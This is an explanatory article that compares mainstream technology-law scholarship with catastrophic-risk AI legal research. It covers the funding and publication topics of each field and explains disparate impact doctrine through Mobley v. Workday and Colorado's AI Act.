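# Mainstream technology-law scholarship and catastrophic-risk AI legal research compared

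## What are the two bodies of legal research, and who funds them?

Two groups of legal scholars study artificial intelligence, and they mostly study different questions. The older and much larger group is the technology-law field, whose members work mostly in law schools and approach computing, data and the internet through existing doctrine, individual rights and documented harms. The other group, which formed around 2020, does catastrophic-risk legal research. Its members study how law could prevent very large harms from advanced AI, up to human extinction, and some of them call the subject "AI safety law."

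A scholar in the established field might ask whether a bank breaks the law when its credit-scoring software rejects Black applicants more often than white ones. A catastrophic-risk researcher might ask whether a government agency has the power to stop a company from training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) if that model could help someone build a biological weapon. Both questions are about statutes, powers and remedies, but the two scholars start from different harms, and different people tend to fund their work.

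### From internet law to AI

The established field grew out of internet law. In the mid-1990s American lawyers argued over whether the internet needed its own body of law. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a 1996 conference that "cyberlaw" made about as much sense as "the law of the horse", because general rules of contract and injury already settle the many disputes that involve horses. Lawrence Lessig answered in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* that software constrains what people can do, much as statutes do, so lawyers should study who designs it. Congress had given the field one of its lasting subjects in 1996 by passing Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

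The field came to AI through earlier work on databases and government computer systems. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that state computer systems that wrongly cut people off from public benefits undermined due process, the government's constitutional duty to follow fair procedures before taking away life, liberty or property. These were early examples of what lawyers now call automated decision systems, software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people in areas such as hiring, credit, bail or benefits. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst turned to employment and examined how well disparate impact doctrine handles software that learns from biased records. That doctrine imposes liability for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

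Two annual meetings connect much of this community. Daniel Solove and Chris Hoofnagle started the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in 2008 as a workshop for unfinished papers. We Robot, which began at the University of Miami in 2012, brings lawyers together with engineers. Ryan Calo, a We Robot regular, explicitly traced the field back to internet law in a 2015 article, *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*.

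Nobody has a good census of the field. Fish and Haskell (2022) tried to make one in *Law and Technology in the US Law School Industry*. They found no reliable database to start from, so they listed all 197 accredited US law schools in a spreadsheet and searched each school's website for technology courses, faculty, centers and journals. The method captures what schools advertise, which is not quite the same as what their professors do. Fish and Haskell also complain that legal scholars seldom examine the conditions of their own work, including grants, and prefer to argue about doctrine. That habit helps explain why the established field's finances are much harder to describe than the other group's.

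### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

Catastrophic-risk legal research has a more definite beginning, though its participants date it differently. According to EA Forum's *Legal Priorities Project*, the idea for a new legal research organization came from an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in 2018. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, through evidence and argument, how to do the most good with limited money and time. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the organization's current description of itself, gives the starting date as 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at the same law school and launched the Legal Priorities Project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. That account does not mention the effective altruism group. The public announcement came in August 2020.

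The founders thought legal scholars should rank problems before picking one to write about. In the podcast interview *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (Hear This Idea, 2021), Winter said scholars should choose among possible questions "using first principles and evidence based reasoning." This approach led Winter's group to the protection of future generations and to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

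A research agenda followed in January 2021. Winter, Schuett and colleagues argued in its first part that legal research neglects this kind of ranking. They then proposed projects in four areas: artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, the design of institutions, and research on legal research itself. The last part covered space governance and animal law. AI was thus one subject among several, and the agenda had little in common with what privacy scholars were discussing at their annual conference.

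The Legal Priorities Project stayed small for its first years. In its review of 2022, it reported the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff, 3.6 of them in research, and spending of about $1.1 million. It ran a one-week summer institute in Oxford, which drew 473 applicants for 35 places, and co-hosted a conference on longtermism and law with the University of Hamburg. Seventy-nine people applied for four senior research posts, but the project made only one hire, mainly because so few senior legal scholars knew anything about longtermism or existential risk.

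The project aimed some of its work at US law reviews. Students edit most of these journals and decide what to publish, usually without the outside expert review that is standard in the sciences. Authors send the same manuscript to many journals at once, then use an offer from one to press a more prestigious one for a quick answer. One of the project's papers, a global survey of law professors on protecting future generations, already had offers from several general law reviews while others were still considering it. Work on a new subject can therefore appear in well-known journals without the approval of the senior scholars in the nearest fields, and publication in a famous journal is weak evidence that specialists found the argument sound.

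In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed. The Legal Priorities Project concluded that law professors and policymakers had become more willing to take AI seriously but less receptive to work that was openly about longtermism. It also expected transformative AI sooner than before, probably from an American laboratory. It therefore planned to do more work on AI risk and on US law, and to write more reports for officials instead of slow academic articles. It would start no new major projects on the general legal protection of future generations, which had been its signature topic. The American doctrines it planned to study included Section 230 and the First Amendment, both long-standing concerns of the established field.

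The organization then narrowed its work to AI and renamed itself the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes three research teams, for US law, EU law and "legal frontiers." The US team studies compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Lawyers find compute attractive as a target for regulation because outsiders can detect and measure it, and because few companies supply the hardware. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The frontiers team's best-known idea is law-following AI, meaning AI agents designed to refuse to break the law, even when instructed to.

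LawAI has grown quickly. It spent $5.1 million in 2025, more than four times the 2022 figure, with about 71% going to staff. Its team grew from 20 to 28 people during the year. Applications to its research fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089. It has also developed ties to government. Winter was a legal adviser to the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and two former LawAI research scholars took jobs at that office in 2025.

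The project's stated mission has changed along with its name. In 2022 it wanted legal research that "mitigates existential risk and promotes the flourishing of future generations." LawAI now says it promotes "security, welfare, and the rule of law." This seems partly a change in wording, given what the project had written about the reception of longtermism after FTX. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, a recommendation addressed to donors, still refers to risks that could "affect the trajectory of human civilization." But the research has changed too. A memo LawAI published in 2025, on whether a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws satisfied the Senate's budget rules, is useful even to people with no view about the far future.

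LawAI is the largest organization to come out of this history, but the newer group also includes the Center for Law & AI Risk. AI Frontiers' *Peter N. Salib* identifies Salib as the center's co-director, an assistant professor at the University of Houston Law Center, and law and policy adviser to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. He thus works at an ordinary American law school while advising an organization that exists because of catastrophic risk.

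### The money

The largest early grant predates the Legal Priorities Project. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records a gift of $1,536,222 in May 2017, which UCLA law professors Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to use to hire two fellows for three years. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has been a leading funder of work on AI risk in general.

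Open Philanthropy's known grants to the Legal Priorities Project were much smaller. It gave $170,000 in general support for legal research on existential risks from AI and biological threats, $75,000 toward a summer research fellowship in law and AI, and $34,000 for research on litigation in South Asia that might advance animal rights, pandemic prevention and AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project — Law & AI Summer Research Fellowship* dates the fellowship to August 2023. The three grants total $279,000, about a quarter of what the project spent in 2022 alone.

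The rest came from similar sources. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, supplied the first two rounds of funding. By the end of 2022, the Legal Priorities Project had applied for 14 grants; ten funders paid in full, three paid in part, and one had yet to decide. The project acknowledged that it had relied mostly on large effective altruist grantmakers and said it wanted other sources. It is hard to tell whether LawAI has found them, because in its 2025 report it thanks foundations and individual donors without naming any. The longtermist share of the $5.1 million could be nearly all of it or much less.

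More recent grants have gone to universities and to training. In the largest, Open Philanthropy gave $2,725,000 to the Governance of AI Lab at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). The lab's head, Noam Kolt, joined the Legal Priorities Project as a research affiliate in 2022. Open Philanthropy has also given $846,265 to the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which tries to draw more academics and lawyers into the subject.

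Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other donor whose name recurs. He gives through a process in which panels of outside advisers score the applicants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $134,000 for the Center for Law and AI Risk. That year's "Fairness Track" panel recommended nothing for the center, but it recommended $326,000 for Brown University's AI Governance Lab and $365,000 for the work of Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies inequality. So Tallinn, who is known for worrying about extinction, was also funding research on unfairness, although the fairness panel's recommendations came to only about an eighth of the money in the round. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists neither LawAI nor the center, but it does list two smaller legal groups, Legal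 Advocates for Safe Science and Technology with $150,000 and the Legal Safety Lab with $101,000.

No comparable list exists for the established field, mainly because its largest source of funding is the law school payroll. A tenured professor who writes about Section 230 needs a salary, a library and some student research assistants, and the university already provides them. New centers often start inside existing ones. For example, UC Law SF (2024) announced an AI Law & Innovation Institute within its Center for Innovation, under that center's director, Robin Feldman.

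The field also receives outside money from foundations and from the companies it studies. Google pledged $2 million to Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society in 2006. In 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman announced a $27 million fund for AI in the public interest, with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and the MIT Media Lab as its academic anchors. More recently the Ford Foundation approved $900,000 over two years for Columbia University's Center for Economic Liberty and Law, which studies the legal control of private economic power. The foundation lists the grant partly under technology.

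The two sides differ more clearly in how much they depend on grants than in how much money they have. If grants ended, most established scholars would go on teaching and writing, with fewer conferences and assistants, but LawAI would have to lay off staff. The funding figures don't establish which side is wealthier. The grants to law-focused recipients listed above, from UCLA in 2017 to the Legal Safety Lab in 2025, total a little under $6 million. The 2017 public-interest fund alone was more than four times that, though only part of it went to legal research.

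### Where the groups overlap

"Longtermist-funded" is a fair description of much of the newer group's money but a poor guide to what each author believes. In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project offered prizes of $2,500 to $30,000 for papers on how cost-benefit analysis should treat catastrophic risk. Two established law professors, Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, shared second place. The entries were anonymous, the judges came from outside the project, and entrants did not have to profess any view about future generations to win. Of the 473 people who applied to that year's summer institute, 85% had little or no previous exposure to longtermism.

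Some authors also work across both bodies of research. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) has among its authors LawAI's O'Keefe and Jonathan Zittrain, who helped found the Berkman Klein Center in the 1990s. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is a visiting senior fellow at LawAI. Both groups also write about liability, including strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even without proof that they were careless.

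The two bodies of research overlap even on algorithmic discrimination, the subject most typical of the established field. LawAI still lists a January 2022 paper by Cecil Abungu on algorithmic discrimination in developing countries. Abungu later started the ILINA fellowship in Nairobi, and in 2025 Tallinn's advisers recommended $369,000 for the ILINA program, part of it from the fairness panel.

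## What does each side write about, by count?

Several counts show that the two groups write about different topics. The counts use different methods, and none is precise enough to make small differences meaningful. The largest count stops in 2018, before catastrophic-risk legal research had formed as a group.

### A topic model of 3,931 articles

In *Return of the AI* (2020), Rosca, Covrig and colleagues searched HeinOnline, a commercial database of law journals, for articles from 1960 to 2018 containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". They found 3,931, too many to read, so they used a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by vocabulary.

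The model ignores grammar and word order and uses only the pattern of which words tend to appear together. It treats every article as a mix of several topics, and every topic as a list of words, each with a probability. An article on autonomous weapons would draw heavily on a topic in which "weapon", "military" and "war" are all likely. The software infers a set of topics that could have produced the word counts, without being given any topics in advance.

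People still have to decide how many topics to look for. Rosca and colleagues tried numbers from 5 to 100 and checked how well each version fitted articles they had held back. The improvement levelled off at around 35 or 40 topics. Two legal researchers then compared several versions by eye and chose the 35-topic one. To name the topics, three researchers read the 20 most heavily weighted words in each and checked their labels against article titles. They could not make sense of three topics and labelled them miscellaneous.

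Many of the other 32 topics have little to do with AI. One covers tax and another covers legal education, because the collection included any article that mentioned the phrase even once. The researchers therefore selected 18 topics that concerned AI or digital technology. These include privacy, surveillance, algorithmic decision-making, internet governance, software licensing, autonomous vehicles, military technology, financial technology and the regulation of innovation. Others, such as knowledge-based systems and information retrieval, reflect an older interest in computers that help lawyers work. That interest dominated the early decades, when there were few articles of any kind. The total number of articles rose sharply from 2016, and privacy, algorithmic decision-making, military technology and autonomous vehicles all became more prominent in the deep learning years.

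None of the 35 labels mentions catastrophe, extinction or anything close to it. This is limited evidence about what legal scholars write, because the articles end in 2018, two years before the public launch of the Legal Priorities Project, and a topic model can't pick out small subjects. If the 3,931 articles were spread evenly, each topic would have about 112, so 30 articles on human extinction would probably have been grouped under robots or weapons.

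The labels can also hide a paper's relevance to catastrophic risk. "An FDA for Algorithms", which is classed under algorithmic decision-making, proposed that a federal agency review some algorithms before they reach the market. Researchers on catastrophic risk now discuss a similar idea for frontier models. The study is good evidence that privacy, surveillance and algorithmic decisions were already large subjects by 2018, but it doesn't reliably show how many lawyers were thinking about catastrophe.

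### What the word "privacy" covers

Privacy dominates the figures below. María Angel's 2024 dissertation, *Privacy’s Algorithmic Turn*, traces what scholars have meant by it through 574 law review articles from 1990 to 2020, most connected with the Privacy Law Scholars Conference or with the work that inspired it. Angel also interviewed fifteen privacy scholars about the field's history. The dissertation is a close reading, so it gives no percentages.

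Angel found that privacy scholars were at first concerned mainly with autonomy, meaning a person's control over their own information. Between 2000 and 2007 they almost unanimously favored the Fair Information Practices, principles meant to give individuals that control. Over time they wrote about many other harms, especially those that arise when a company or agency processes data it already holds. By the end of the 2010s, several wanted outright duties and prohibitions that would take power away from corporations. Angel connects this shift with changing ideas about what kind of society privacy law should serve.

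So a paper filed under privacy in 2025 may be about software that guesses people's emotions, or about personal data in AI training sets, and have little to do with secrets. PLSC's 2026 program, *2026 Privacy Law Scholars Conference* (2026), included a discussion called "Is AI Law Privacy Law?", whose organizers asked whether the conference needed a new name.

Privacy seems to be a less common topic outside the conference. Scholastica (2025), which runs a submission system for law reviews, listed the 25 most common keywords on articles accepted through its system that year. Constitutional law ranked first, civil rights fifth, technology seventh, artificial intelligence tenth, race eighteenth and privacy twentieth.

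The list covers all of law, so it helps correct for the narrower focus of a privacy conference, but it doesn't give the number of articles behind each keyword. Scholastica asks readers not to treat it as a ranking, although the keywords appear in descending order. The 25 keywords don't include national security, liability or catastrophic risk. They do include climate change, at number 24, so law reviews regularly publish on at least one very large danger. An article on frontier models could have the keyword "artificial intelligence" or "regulation", and readers couldn't tell from the list.

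### A tally of 229 titles

A more direct comparison sorts recent work from each side into the same subjects. The sample for the established field is the 79 papers on the program that PLSC (2025) published and the 75 main papers on the 2026 program, leaving out short papers and discussion sessions. The sample for the newer group is 75 LawAI publications, 30 from 2025 and 45 from 2026. The 2025 titles come from LawAI's annual report and website lists, although LawAI puts its output for that year at more than 30. They include blog posts and formal comments to government. The 2026 titles come from two versions of LawAI's *Research* page that together cover January to May and August to November, and they leave out blog posts.

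Each title counts once, under its main subject, judging by the title and, for the conference, the short summary on the program. If two subjects fit equally well, the title counts under whichever is higher in the table.

| Subject | PLSC 2025 | PLSC 2026 | LawAI 2025 | LawAI 2026 | PLSC share, both years | LawAI share, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing, criminal justice and state surveillance | 16 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 16% | 1% |
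| Automated decisions and discrimination | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| Platforms, online speech and likeness | 9 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 15% | 0% |
| Data and consumer privacy | 39 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 48% | 3% |
| Liability, insurance and remedies | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1% | 16% |
| Oversight of advanced models | 1 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 1% | 35% |
| AI systems' own conduct and legal status | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0% | 11% |
| Security, international relations and executive power | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0% | 13% |
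| Technology regulation in general, and other | 8 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 12% | 21% |
| Total | 79 | 75 | 30 | 45 | | |

The first four subjects account for 86% of the conference papers and 4% of LawAI's publications. The next four account for 1% of the conference papers and 75% of LawAI's.

"Oversight of advanced models" covers compute thresholds, safety testing, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. "AI systems' own conduct" covers law-following AI and the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. "Likeness" means the use of someone's face or voice, including in deepfakes.

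Few titles break the pattern. Three are LawAI's: an article on balancing safety and privacy when people misuse AI, a commentary on a lawsuit over California's rules for disclosing training data, and "Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?", which counts as criminal justice only because of the tie-breaking rule.

The only PLSC paper about oversight of advanced models, by Amina Abdu and Abigail Jacobs, examines the language of "standards" in debates about AI evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. According to PLSC's summary, it discusses how this language lends authority to the tests and to the people who design them. In January 2025, LawAI listed a report about the same kind of tests, called "Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?" Its title assumes that someone should develop them, while Abdu and Jacobs ask where the testers' authority comes from.

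### How far to trust the tally

A privacy conference overrepresents privacy. It may also overrepresent policing, since much American privacy law concerns the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The conference's European counterpart has the same bias, so it can't serve as a check. Leiden Law School's *Programme Privacy Law Scholars Conference Europe 2025* (2025) begins with a paper that had already appeared on the American program. We Robot, the meeting of lawyers and engineers, would probably give more room to liability and the legal status of machines.

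Deleting the privacy row, as a rough correction, leaves 80 conference papers. Of these, 30% are on policing and criminal justice, 29% on platforms and speech, 24% on general regulation, and 15% on automated decisions and discrimination. There is still one paper on oversight of advanced models.

Most of the conference papers aren't about AI, which is another possible objection to comparing them with an AI institute's work. Only 15 of the 79 papers in 2025 (19%) mention AI in their title or summary, and 21 of the 75 in 2026 (28%), counting one on large language models. But these 36 papers are spread across topics in much the same way as the rest. Sixteen are about data and privacy, and eight are about automated decisions or discrimination. The increase in AI papers, if it lasts, seems more important than how they divide by topic. It suggests that the established field is turning toward AI while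 still studying its own questions.

The rule for ties also affects the result. It puts three papers on the liability of online platforms in the platform row, including one on how a federal appeals court interprets Section 230. It also puts two papers on privacy and national security in the privacy row, including one by Peter Swire and Samm Sacks on personal data as a "dual use" technology with civilian and military uses. Moving all five into the middle four rows would raise the conference's share there from 1% to about 5%. A different reader would move other titles too. Some of LawAI's titles are hard to place without a summary, and "Liberalism Forever" is under general regulation because no other row fit better.

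The two samples also contain different kinds of writing. Conference papers are drafts, and PLSC warns in its archive that their ideas often change during the workshop. LawAI's list counts a book on global AI governance and a comment on the week's news as one item each. Of its 45 titles from 2026, 22 are commentaries and 19 are research articles. Six of the research articles are about oversight of advanced models and five are about liability, so liability is more prominent in the group's longer work than in the table as a whole. None of the 19 is mainly about privacy, policing, platforms or discrimination.

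LawAI can also respond to events much faster than a conference can. Seven of its 30 titles from 2025 are about the political fight over whether the federal government could stop states from passing their own AI laws. These seven account for most of its entries under general regulation. The conference's 2025 entries in that row included Julie Cohen on technology oligarchs, and Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon on technology companies' influence over regulators. General regulation is the only row where both sides have a substantial share, but they write about different subjects within it.

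### Whose publications are on LawAI's list?

LawAI's list is also broader than its own staff's work. It includes articles by affiliates and outside authors, and LawAI added some of them long after publication. A version from early 2025 lacks five titles that LawAI later listed for August 2024 to January 2025. They include "Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer" by Peter Salib and a report on AI agents whose first author is Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Because of this breadth, the list represents the newer group better, but it is a less accurate measure of what LawAI itself chose to work on.

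A few people write much of the catastrophic-risk research. In mid-2026, LawAI's website listed 85 publications since 2021. Charlie Bullock wrote or co-wrote 18 of them, and Mackenzie Arnold 15. Bullock also worked on most of the 2025 pieces on state AI laws, so one researcher's interests can shift the shares in the table by several percentage points.

The website also tags those 85 publications by subject, which gives a check that doesn't depend on the coding rule above. Only six are tagged "Rights, Fairness & Privacy", while fifty are tagged "Good Governance & Institutions" and eight "Liability & Insurance". A publication can have several tags. Six is still more than the table suggests, partly because the tags cover the institute's early years, when it published the paper on algorithmic discrimination in developing countries.

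Counting titles also hides the people who write on both sides. At the 2025 privacy conference, Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham Law School presented a paper, written with two co-authors, on helping victims of abuse keep their personal information from their abusers. In August 2025, LawAI listed Sharma's article with Parth Nobel and Alan Rozenshtein on which parts of an AI system should be open to the public. Justin Curl, who spoke at the same conference about police searches, later wrote an article with Rozenshtein, also listed by LawAI, on where governments should intervene in AI. Sharma and Curl each chose different subjects for the two audiences. The count doesn't show how much of the gap in the table comes from choices like these and how much from scholars who work on only one side.

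### The 2024 list of open questions

LawAI is only one organization, so its publications might reflect its own strategy more than the newer group's interests. A 2024 research agenda gives a second view of those interests. In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety. Eight law professors and fellows then published a list of research topics, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), in which they argued for "AI safety law" as a field and invited other scholars to join.

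The list has 64 questions under twelve headings. The first heading covers background matters, such as how to define the system that a law regulates and whether frontier models should need a license. The other eleven are areas of law:

| Heading | Questions |
|---|---|
| Key background questions | 10 |
| Constitutional and administrative law | 9 |
| National security and military law | 8 |
| International law | 6 |
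| Private law | 6 |
| Tax law | 5 |
| Criminal law and procedure | 4 |
| Political economy | 4 |
| Corporate law and financial regulation | 4 |
| Antitrust law | 3 |
| Intellectual property law | 3 |
| Environmental law | 2 |

The agenda has no heading for privacy, civil rights or discrimination, and none of those words appears in any of its 64 questions. This is a little surprising, because the agenda defines its subject as large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom" and names mass surveillance and totalitarianism among the dangers. The eight authors also included people who knew the established field, among them Sharma and Matthew Tokson, who writes mainly on the Fourth Amendment.

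A few questions come close to that field's concerns. They cover limits on the government's power to investigate AI companies, the First Amendment, and how to share the benefits of AI fairly, but they approach these subjects from the perspective of safety. The First Amendment question, for example, is about how far free speech protections restrict the regulation of unsafe AI. A scholar at the privacy conference would be more likely to ask what those protections should do for the people who use the technology, as Inyoung Cheong did there in 2025.

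Most of the questions are about how an established legal doctrine would apply in a new kind of emergency. One is whether a government that shut down a dangerous model would have to pay the owner, as it must when it takes land for a road. Another is whether competing companies would break antitrust law by agreeing to pause development. A specialist in property or competition law could work on these questions without holding any view about extinction. In this respect the agenda looks more familiar to law schools than the table of publications does.

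Arbel and colleagues call the list preliminary and say it reflects the views of a small group at a single meeting. The number of questions under a heading may reflect only who attended, and the group may have left out some subjects because it thought other people were already addressing them.

LawAI has since drawn up its own shorter list, naming eight subjects for future research in its report on 2025. They include AI models that governments build themselves, the use of AI inside the companies that develop it, and the closing of legal loopholes. Privacy and discrimination are again absent, but three of the eight are the use of AI in government, the automation of legal processes, and technology that would give citizens more power in dealing with the law. Scholars in the established field have been writing about the first two of these since they began studying automated benefits systems.

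## Should legal duties follow from unfair decisions or from the scale of a model?

A law on AI has to specify what triggers its duties. Most scholars in the established technology-law field choose a decision about a person, and argue that a company that uses software to reject a job applicant or a borrower should have to answer for the result. LawAI and its allies usually choose an earlier trigger, the amount of compute a developer used to train a model, which applies whether or not anyone outside the company has used the model.

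Legislatures have adopted both approaches. Colorado's duties for software used in hiring, lending and similar decisions begin on January 1, 2027. The EU and California already impose duties based on how much compute was used to train a model.

### How hiring software reproduces bias

Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) is still the standard account of the problem with automated decisions. It examines data mining, which means searching large sets of records for patterns that predict something. For example, an employer gives a computer the records of past employees and marks the ones who did well. The software finds the details that set those employees apart and uses them to score new applicants. The scores can disadvantage a group even if nobody intends to discriminate.

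Barocas and Selbst's *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) goes through the process step by step for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Bias can enter as soon as the employer decides what to predict. "Good employee" is too vague for a computer, so the employer has to pick something measurable, such as sales or time in the job. Reasonable people could defend either choice, but if women at a firm have tended to leave sooner than men, a model that predicts time in the job will rank women lower than one that predicts sales would.

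The examples that software learns from can also be bad. If managers used to reject applicants from historically Black colleges, software that learns from their decisions will mark down applicants from those colleges too. If supervisors underrated disabled workers who performed as well as others, the software will treat those ratings as accurate. And a firm that hired few older people will have few records of older people doing well, so the software has little chance to learn to recognize good older applicants.

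Some details about job applicants are too coarse to judge them accurately. Employers give a lot of weight to the reputation of an applicant's university because the information is free, although it may reveal little about the person's skills. Members of some minorities graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so employers who rely on reputation misjudge them more often. Employers could gather better information but may decide that it costs too much.

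The hardest problem arises when the data are accurate. Evolv, a company that sold software for predicting which workers would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. American neighborhoods are racially segregated, so that distance can also reveal race. Evolv stopped using it, but other companies continued to. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strongly a useful predictor must correlate with race before an employer should stop using it.

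An employer could use such details to discriminate on purpose and hide it. Barocas and Selbst worried less about that, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer has little need for an expensive way to hide it.

### The four-fifths rule and the employer's defense

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An applicant can sue over intentional discrimination, but an employer that trusted its software usually had no such intent. The applicant must then rely on disparate impact, a theory that does not require proof of intent. The Supreme Court accepted the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. The requirements shut out most Black workers and had no demonstrated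 connection to doing the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

The applicant first has to show that a practice affects one group more than another. Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for this in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures. A selection rate for any group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact.

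Suppose a screening program considers 80 white applicants and 40 Black applicants, and chooses 48 of the white applicants and 12 of the Black applicants:

- White applicants: 48 / 80 = 60%
- Black applicants: 12 / 40 = 30%
- Ratio: 30% / 60% = 0.5

The ratio is well below 0.8. To clear the line, the program would have had to choose 20 Black applicants, a rate of 50%.

The ratio can be misleading when the numbers are small. With ten applicants in each group, choosing six from one and three from the other also gives 0.5, but chance could easily produce that gap. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance. In the example with 120 applicants, the gap is about 3.1 standard deviations, and the Supreme Court has treated anything beyond two or three as suspicious.

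An employer with a bad ratio can still win the case by showing that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity." Courts disagree about how strict this test is, and some require only a significant correlation between the score and job performance. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can supply that evidence with a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores do better at the job.

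Barocas and Selbst thought the law would struggle most here. Data mining looks for correlations with job performance, so an employer whose model works will often already have the evidence needed to defend it. They divided the problem cases into models that are not good enough and models that are too good. The law can in theory deal with an inaccurate model, because the employer will have trouble validating it. An accurate model that relies on something like distance from work is likely to pass, even if housing segregation produced the pattern it found.

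The inaccurate models may be harder to catch than this suggests, because an employer will probably validate its software against its own performance reviews. If supervisors underrated Black employees in those reviews, software that predicts the reviews well will look valid.

If the employer proves its defense, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt. In the example, another version of the program might choose 42 white applicants and 18 Black applicants. The employer would still get 60 people, but the selection rates would be 52.5% and 45%, for a ratio of about 0.86. If this version predicted performance about as well, the applicant would have a strong case. But applicants would have difficulty finding such a version, because they usually don't have access to the data and the model,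 which the employer or its software supplier holds.

The law also limits how an employer may fix its own software. The 1991 act forbids adjusting test scores by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic candidates would have been promoted. Testing several models before using any of them is legally safer than changing the results afterward, though lawyers still disagree about how far an employer may go.

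Barocas and Selbst traced this trouble to two theories of what discrimination law is for. Under anticlassification, the law should stop people from being treated differently because of race or sex. Under antisubordination, it should also improve the position of groups that have been kept down. The theories often lead to the same result, but they conflict when an employer must consider race to stop a neutral-looking program from excluding people.

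### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American test of these ideas is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software that many large employers use to handle job applications. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Mobley claims that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's system without success.

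Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the disparate impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent when its software screened applicants for them. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claim. In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, which could add a very large number of people. Age claims come under a separate statute with an easier defense, since an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

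Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported that the judge in the Workday case had refused that June to dismiss discrimination claims. Workday had also disputed whether California's civil rights laws applied. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this odd, because a California company that escaped its own state's law might have to answer to the laws of every other state.

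These rulings matter mainly because they let applicants sue the software's supplier. None of them decides whether the software discriminated. Barocas and Selbst wrote mostly about an employer mining its own records, but when the same flawed program screens an applicant at 100 companies, suing one employer won't solve the problem.

### The federal order against disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley's right to sue Workday in a 2024 court brief. The case depends on the doctrine of disparate impact, which the federal government had turned against a year later. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules under every statute that contains them. The EEOC then told its staff to close its remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of September.

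An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue. But they have lost the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins. That loss matters a good deal when the evidence is inside a supplier's software.

The federal government also attacked state law. In 2024, Colorado passed the country's first broad statute on AI discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting programs meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This argument is a strong form of the anticlassification theory. If courts accepted it in full, the disparate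 impact part of Title VII would probably not survive. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI also argued that the statute was too vague and burdened interstate commerce.

### What is left of Colorado's AI Act

The courts never had to decide whether Colorado's 2024 act was constitutional as passed. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The legislature then voted 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House to replace the act, and the governor signed the new one on May 14.

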